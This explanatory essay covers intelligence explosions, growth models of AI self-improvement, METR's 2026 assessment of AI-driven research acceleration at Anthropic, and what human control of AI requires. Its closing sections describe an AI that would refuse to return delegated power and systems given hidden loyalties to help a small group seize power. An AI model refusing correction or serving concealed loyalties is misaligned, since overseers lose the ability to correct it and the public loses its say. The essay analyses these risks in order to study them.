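# Whether humans could steer an intelligence explosion, and who would bear the costs of a rushed transition

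## What an intelligence explosion is, and why a fast transition worries people

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that do AI research, so that years of advances arrive within months or less. The idea is more than sixty years old, but for most of that time few people discussed it outside internet forums, popular books and a small circle of academics. By 2026 the leading AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research, and some of the people running that effort were publicly worried about where it led. Their critics and colleagues share the worry that such progress would be too fast for people to direct, and that its risks and losses would fall on people who had no say in its pace.

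### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described the core of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

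Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive", Good meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it.

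The version that people now quote is from a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations of the passage omit that condition, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* includes it.

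In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the steps of the argument. If people build a machine more intelligent than any human, it will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. Because humans designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows. Chalmers added that this holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of inclination to continue, and active prevention. The argument therefore allows for people to see an explosion coming and decide against it.

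Good's argument alone also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how soon the next would follow, and the worry about a fast transition depends on both large gains and short intervals. If the second machine improved on the first by 10 points on some scale of ability, the third on the second by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never get more than 20 points above the start. Chalmers treated pace separately, distinguishing an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers shorten the time it takes to design the next computers. Either could happen without the other. If speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, it grows without limit before the end of the fourth year, though physics would stop a real process before then.

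### What the terms mean now

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition used today: a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people with a direct stake in the matter, such as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The definition concerns the rate of progress, which outsiders can in principle measure, and does not require unlimited growth or a single machine that rewrites itself.

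AI could raise that rate by improving hardware (the quality and quantity of the computing equipment used to train and run AI systems) or software (the data, algorithms, code and research processes). Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost at once. A software-driven explosion would therefore run on computers that already exist. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at a running cost like today's, the computing power of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. This larger workforce would build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce further.

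The software route is also harder to see from outside. A chip factory takes years to build, and the public can see it going up. But AI companies first use the relevant systems internally, as Chan and colleagues point out, and could automate much of their research before anyone else knew.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Chalmers used a stricter standard, a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Both definitions describe a level of ability, whereas "intelligence explosion" describes a rate of change. People might reach superintelligence slowly, over decades, and an intelligence explosion might stop before reaching it.

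Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems repeatedly design and build their own more capable successors. People use the term in different ways, which causes confusion. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it to mean a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says clearly that nobody had built one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses it for the whole range from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By 2026, recursive self-improvement was well under way in Ord's sense but still a forecast in Anthropic's. The narrower meaning is more useful for discussing human control because it marks the point at which people are no longer needed to produce the next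 system.

The transition is the period in which society moves from relying on human work and judgement to relying mainly on advanced AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), similarly describes "a transition to a world with incredibly intelligent machines". The transition is broader than the explosion because it includes workplaces, hospitals, courts and armies as well as laboratories, and these may change much more slowly than the AI does. As Anthropic conceded, more intelligence cannot reveal in advance what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. Rushing the transition means letting AI capabilities grow faster than safety research and public decision-making can follow, when a slower course was available. Most critics of haste favour pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities grow, which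 need not mean stopping.

### Where things stood in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Volume of code is a poor proxy for research, but other measures also rose. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's next target as an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind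 the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeeded.

### The argument against rushing

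The two concerns combine into an argument with four premises.

1. The speed premise: AI progress could become so fast that years of advances take months.
2. The steering premise: at that speed, humans would lose the ability to steer.
3. The distribution premise: the costs would fall largely on people other than those who choose the speed.
4. The imposition premise: it is wrong to impose such risks and costs on people who have had no fair say.

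The conclusion is that the transition should not be rushed.

The speed premise is a claim about what is possible rather than a prediction, but it still needs evidence. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence so far preliminary and mixed, though on balance consistent with an explosion. Skeptics include the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

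Steering means noticing where AI development is going, choosing another course if necessary, carrying out that choice and correcting it later. Each of these takes time, which is the basic reason to think that a fast transition would make steering harder. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably accelerate the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside the AI company and society's efforts to understand and respond. Chan and colleagues observe, for example, that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and administer it to each recipient. Ord also argues that recursive self-improvement would make each new release a bigger jump, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems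 do before much more powerful ones arrived.

The same authors note that defence might keep up with attack in largely digital fields such as computer security, and that AI could accelerate safety research too. The steering premise therefore doesn't simply follow from the speed premise, because it also depends on which activities AI accelerates most. It could hold even if AI systems were perfectly obedient, since people could still make bad decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress, compressed into a much shorter period, to confront people with hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital beings.

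The distribution premise concerns who would be harmed if the transition went badly. A few companies, and the governments able to constrain them, set the pace. The possible harms include lost jobs, biological and cyber attacks, and at the extreme a loss of control over AI that marginalises or kills everyone. In 1962, Good predicted that cheap robots would cause unemployment, and thought the machines would have to give economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused. The people who set the pace would not escape a catastrophe themselves, and the benefits could spread widely too. But those people can hope for profit, power and a place in history in return for their share of the risk, while most of the people who bear the rest of it have no such prospect and no way to refuse.

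The imposition premise is a moral claim, so no measurement of AI progress could confirm or refute it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorse something similar. OpenAI holds that people everywhere should have a meaningful voice in how frontier AI develops, and that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Anthropic wants people outside AI companies to take part in the deliberation. Neither company has offered outsiders a vote or a veto, and both were pressing ahead with automation when they wrote this, so it is hard to tell how much weight they give the principle when it conflicts with their schedules.

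People can accept some of these premises without the others, and some do. Someone may expect researchers to keep control of increasingly capable systems, with those systems' help, and still object that the resulting job losses would fall on workers who never agreed to them. Someone else may not object to how the harm is distributed, because a loss of control would hurt developers and bystanders alike, and want a slower pace only to avoid the disaster. A person who rejects the speed premise can still worry about whether a thirty-year transition would be fair.

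The two problems also need different remedies. A private agreement among the same few companies to slow down might restore the ability to steer, but everyone else would have as little say as before. A fair public vote for full speed would largely answer the premise that the transition is being imposed on people, but it would not make the transition any easier to steer. What humanity should do also differs from what any one company should do. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warns that one which merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

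The main argument against waiting is that it would also lead to deaths. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. If so, some people who would have lived under a faster transition will die under a slower one, and for them even a high risk might be worth accepting. Good also saw a reason to hurry. The paper in which he made control a condition opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Pachocki, who wants slowdowns to become commonplace, thinks the strongest argument for speed is that people may soon need much smarter AI to protect themselves against the dangers posed by other AI.

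Someone can accept all four premises and still make this claim, because it is an objection to the step from them to the conclusion. Delaying progress, like rushing it, is a choice that a few people make for many. A patient who dies because slower progress delayed a treatment has no more say in the pace than a worker who loses a job because progress was fast.

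## How fast progress could become, and how sure we can be

The risks of rushing and the harms of waiting both depend on how fast AI could improve. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the argument that AI could improve very fast rests on a growth model, estimates of how much progress past research effort has produced, and, since November 2026, one outside group's look at a leading company's internal data.

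### The feedback loop

In each round of the loop, a larger workforce of AI systems builds a better system, which enlarges the workforce again. The new system either does research better than the last one or does the same research with less computing power, so the company can run more copies on the same chips.

Chan and colleagues based their estimate of at least millions of automated researchers on the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would match the daily output of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Efficiency gains at today's pace would then enlarge a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United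 States took seventy years to grow that much.

Such figures probably overstate what the workforce could do, since many copies of one system would duplicate each other's efforts and compete for the same chips. Technology also already has feedback loops, such as better chips powering better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think this loop may differ from earlier ones in how much of the work AI would do in each round.

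### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A larger workforce finds improvements faster, but the easiest improvements go first, and each further one takes more work. Economists who study innovation express both effects in one line:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and the growth rate is the proportion by which A rises in a given time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

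As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and if β is larger, progress slows. The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. Chan et al. and Ord both use this equation, but Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ = β, and they equal each other whenever β is 1.

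Suppose that β is 1 and that software is improving at a rate that would triple its quality in a year. With r at 1.5, the pace rises with the square root of A, so it reaches ten times its starting value when A has grown a hundredfold. At a constant pace that growth would take 4.2 years, but because the pace climbs along the way, it takes about 1.6. With r at 0.8, AI still does all the research and the software still improves, but the hundredfold gain takes almost seven years, and by then the pace has fallen to about 40% of its starting value. Small differences in r matter a great deal, as the same calculation shows for other values:

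| r | Time for software to improve a hundredfold | Pace at that point, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 years | 0.4 times |
| 1.0 | 4.2 years | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 10 times |
| 1.9 | 1.0 year | 63 times |

The main estimates of r for AI come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the three values and assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. On these assumptions, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

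These estimates are weak, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, a rough proxy. They also measured how efficiently developers train models, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently developers can run them.

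The data come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high. The average λ of 1.40 may be a sign of this problem, since it would mean that doubling a team more than doubles its output. In the standard model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

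Other gaps would make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

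Taken literally, the equation with r above 1 makes A infinite within a finite time, after 1.8 years in the example with r at 1.5. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he shows that the result depends on the exact form of the equation. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of with a power of A, progress still accelerates, but A stays finite at every date. An r above 1 therefore implies acceleration, but how extreme it would become depends on details that nobody has measured.

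### What could slow the loop

The equation accounts for diminishing returns through β. These have been severe in computer hardware, farming and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken ever more researchers. But the simple version of the equation leaves out data, computing power for experiments, training time and tasks that AI cannot do.

Researchers test most new ideas by running experiments, and adding researchers does not by itself add chips to run them on. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training by the same proportion. It is unclear whether experiments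 have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. But small tests don't reveal the full value of some of the best ideas, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in small ones.

Data limits progress more in some fields than in others. By 2028 the supply of text on the internet will be growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by having a model generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. The same method suits AI research, because an AI system can change some code, run it and see the result, but it often doesn't suit biology, where the result may depend on a slow and costly experiment. An intelligence explosion might therefore put AI far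 ahead of people in software and mathematics while it advanced more slowly elsewhere.

Tasks that are hard to automate can hold back everything else. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and left the remaining tenth untouched, the project would go only ten times faster. In theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still set off an intelligence explosion, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Many researchers suspect that judgement will be one of them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two said more specifically that the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones.

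Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round of the loop needed a new training run of that length, there could be at most four rounds a year, however good the automated researchers were. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that economists' models have neglected it. Growth towards infinity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can't shorten the rounds any further. Companies can shorten them to some extent by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by reaching the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how short the rounds can get.

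### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic gave a small team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, access to internal data for eleven weeks from August to October. The team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI usage, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

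METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. Good scores on tasks with clear answers may also be weak evidence of how well models do messier work.

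METR thought AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this figure substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The 80% estimate matters more for the speed premise than the doubling does, because a company that speeds up by hiring people or buying chips has not shown that AI can drive its own improvement.

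It is also the figure that outsiders are least able to check. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it said much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations.

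Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is wary of the report for other reasons. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains if people think its product is improving itself. But METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's public estimate had also been lower than METR's. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below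 two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. A company trying to exaggerate is unlikely to have chosen the more modest wording for the public version.

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both software and chips. If growth in chips has not sped up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that labour has risen about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.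 Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, had earlier calculated a lower bound. Code merged per contributor per day at Anthropic had risen eightfold, and Kwa inferred that coding tools alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If Cotra's estimate is closer to the truth, a tenfold gain in labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress, so the frictions are already offsetting most of the labour that AI adds.

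### Forecasts and doubts

People often conflate the claim that AI will soon do all AI research with the claim that progress will keep accelerating once it does. Davidson (2026), who studies AI at the research organisation Forethought and co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, separates the two in *Updates from METR report*. He became much more confident in the first claim and moderately more confident in the second.

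For the second, he went through the feedback loop stage by stage. METR's findings made him much more confident that better models add a lot of research labour, because labour had grown far more than he would have expected from the rise in scores. He became only slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort, which also includes experiments. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that labour barely helps unless chips keep pace. But it does not test a more moderate view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He also became a bit more confident that research effort produces better models, since some recent gains seem to have come more easily than expected. Overall, he thought accelerating progress "could still go either way".

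The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted more strongly. Its August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), reported that the group's expectations had barely changed. Its most bullish member then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Less than three months later, the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all expected such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

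They reached these dates by extending several kinds of evidence. The recent trend in research judgement gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is only limited reassurance, because they draw heavily on data from one company, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasts. The group's own model had also done badly on an important test. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the 1.7 times that the group now inferred from METR's figures.

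The group has changed its mind before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November they thought that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasts that change this much with new evidence are a poor basis for a precise date, even if they are honest. Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

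Naam made the opposing case in September, before METR's report. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, ideas keep getting harder to find, and the industry needs exponentially more resources to keep up its pace. He also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's findings count against that last point. According to Mowshowitz, it could have seemed right at the time because, apart from one jump, scores for publicly available models were consistent with a steady trend, and the speed-up became clear only when unreleased models were added.

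The rest of Naam's argument is stronger. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, so its results don't show how much harder real research is. A feedback loop can also double the pace of progress while companies keep adding chips and staff, but be too weak to continue if they stopped. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems were probably approaching it. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and called for better data.

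In interviews that Field and colleagues conducted in August and September 2025, AI researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts included technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

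The two groups have different incentives as well as different evidence. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but people who believe in an explosion are more likely to join such companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that talk of an explosion could damage their reputations. The sample was also small and not random (25 of the 182 people invited took part), and the interviews predate nearly all the evidence of acceleration. They are useful for the reasons they record for belief and doubt, but they cannot show how common either view is now.

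### How much time there would be for decisions

Under the growth model, most of the time for decisions would come at the beginning. In the example with r at 1.5, the pace doubles after eleven months, reaches ten times its starting value nine months later, and reaches a hundred times two months after that. Three-month training runs might prevent the final jump. But people who waited for the pace to double before acting would have used up more than half of the time before it rose tenfold. The example starts when AI does all AI research, which had not happened by late 2026, so the doubling at Anthropic does not mean that the first eleven months are over.

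Warnings may also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Almost four months later, even with METR's unusual access to the data, the two had still not settled whether the threshold had been crossed. If the pace of progress doubled, four months would bring as much progress as eight did before. The problem may get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

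An r below 1 would not guarantee a comfortable pace either. Davidson points out that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it did not keep accelerating, because so much labour would arrive at once. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on an explosion at all. Steering depends mainly on how much AI changes in the time people take to respond, and that could become unmanageable without any runaway process.

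Forecasters predicting when this might begin often use the same words to mean different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks humanity could pass the point of no return that year, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, but he thinks this is unlikely. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, and Naam doesn't expect a sudden explosion any time soon.

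The evidence therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion could happen, perhaps within a year or two, but it does not show that one is likely. Mowshowitz concludes that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or much later. A safeguard that takes two years to build would be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, but might be ready in time if Patel's is, and the published evidence cannot settle which forecast is correct.

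## What it means for humans to steer

How much time people need depends on what they have to do. To steer, they must be able to notice what is happening, choose a response, carry it out and correct mistakes. A government isn't steering if it sees a danger but can't make companies stop, or if it could close every data centre in the country but learns of the danger too late.

### What control requires

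Many people have warned that humanity could lose control to AI, but few have defined control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition based on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success is not inevitable. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because they couldn't reliably win again.

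Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. They need a control loop, which means they steer by repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. And those who carry out parts of a plan must not undermine the whole, as truck drivers would if they ignored their company's delivery schedule.

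Humanity has occasionally completed the cycle. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer, which chemicals called CFCs were thinning. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, governments signed a treaty in 1987 to restrict the chemicals, and the layer is slowly recovering.

The capacity requirement comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who set out the "law of requisite variety" in 1956. Roughly, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. If twelve things can go wrong and each response fixes at most one of them, a controller with four responses can deal with at most four.

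Timing matters as well as number. A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, and even a powerful one is useless if its thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Someone may also have set the heater never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and the room stays warm only if the heater will produce enough heat. A government with the legal power to halt a training run is similarly limited if no minister is willing to use that power.

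A fast transition would strain this capacity in two ways. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a legislature that revised its rules every year would face the equivalent of a decade of change at today's pace between revisions. AI could also cause more disturbances, for example by swamping courts with fake evidence. People can lose control in this way even if no AI gains it and no AI is close to superintelligence.

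### Alignment, oversight and good outcomes

An AI system is aligned if it wants the right things, or at least acts as if it does. Alignment would make steering easier, but people could have either without the other. Obedient AI systems might serve a thousand competing companies while nobody could restrain the competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a society can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions exactly. People might also steer well enough with imperfectly aligned systems, if they could test them, limit their access and replace the bad ones.

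Oversight means watching a particular system and being able to stop it. A company might oversee all its own models even if nobody oversees the industry as a whole. People can steer without closely overseeing everything. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep, and a manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers will probably get worse research. Handing a task to AI can therefore give people more control over the things they care about.

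Steering also differs from getting a good outcome. People can get a good outcome through luck or someone else's goodwill, and they can steer into disaster. A democracy that votes for a ruinous war with full knowledge of the risks is still steering.

### When it becomes too late

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning to reduce the risk of a takeover should care about the point of no return, when human decisions stop making a difference, rather than the takeover itself. That point might come years before familiar milestones such as the release of a superhuman AI system.

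The point of no return for AI depends on who is acting and what they can do. A loaded tanker that needs several kilometres to stop passes its point of no return long before it hits the rocks, but a tug standing by would make that point come later. For AI, the point could come earlier for the public than for the head of an AI company, and a rehearsed plan for shutting down data centres would postpone it for both. If humans lost influence gradually over several years, any single date would be a simplification.

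Lock-in occurs when some feature of the world becomes very likely to last for a very long time. It often accompanies a point of no return, but either can happen without the other. People could lose all influence over a world that kept changing, or they could lock in one good thing, such as a ban on slavery, and go on steering everything else.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists several events that are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today and could have extremely lasting effects. They include a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space and the creation of institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly all human intellectual work). Past regimes ended partly because rulers died, officials disobeyed and later generations reinterpreted the rules. AI enforcers could copy themselves, check the copies against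 the original and apply the same rules indefinitely, including any mistakes in them.

### A well-meaning AI in charge

If AI made every important decision without asking anyone's permission, humans would not be steering, even if it gave them long and comfortable lives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. They note that this could happen amid material prosperity.

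They also hold that delegation alone is not enough. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Whether they still steer depends on what would happen if they changed their minds. If the AI would give up its power on request, and people could then run things themselves or appoint a different system, they have delegated as a patient delegates to a surgeon. If it would refuse, they live well only as long as it keeps treating them well.

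An AI with this much influence would also affect what people asked for. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes towards conservative positions. The change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. A benevolent AI with far more influence than a news feed could ensure that nobody ever wanted power back, so it would never have to refuse to return it. People would count as steering only if they could also form goals that the AI had not given them.

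A world steered by AI instead of humans would not necessarily be bad. Some people would reasonably prefer good government to self-government, while others think people have an interest in shaping their own future even if someone else would do it better. Humans also have a practical reason to want to steer. Nobody can be sure in advance that the AI's idea of a good life is right, and if it is wrong, a population that can't correct the AI has no remedy.

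### A few people in charge

Chin and colleagues stress that control always belongs to someone in particular. If AI systems obey only a handful of humans, that group has a great deal of control and everyone else has lost it. For humanity to steer, people outside the group must be able to find out what it is doing, object and force a correction.

In 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could make it much easier for a small group to seize power. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many helpers, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

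The three researchers described several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that governments and armies later came to rely on. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons better than anyone else. An intelligence explosion would make this last danger worse, because if progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

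Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a government already in office can't antagonise its own police and army too much, since they might disobey or let others overthrow it. Automated forces would not constrain it in this way, and AI surveillance might let the state stop protests before they put pressure on anyone.

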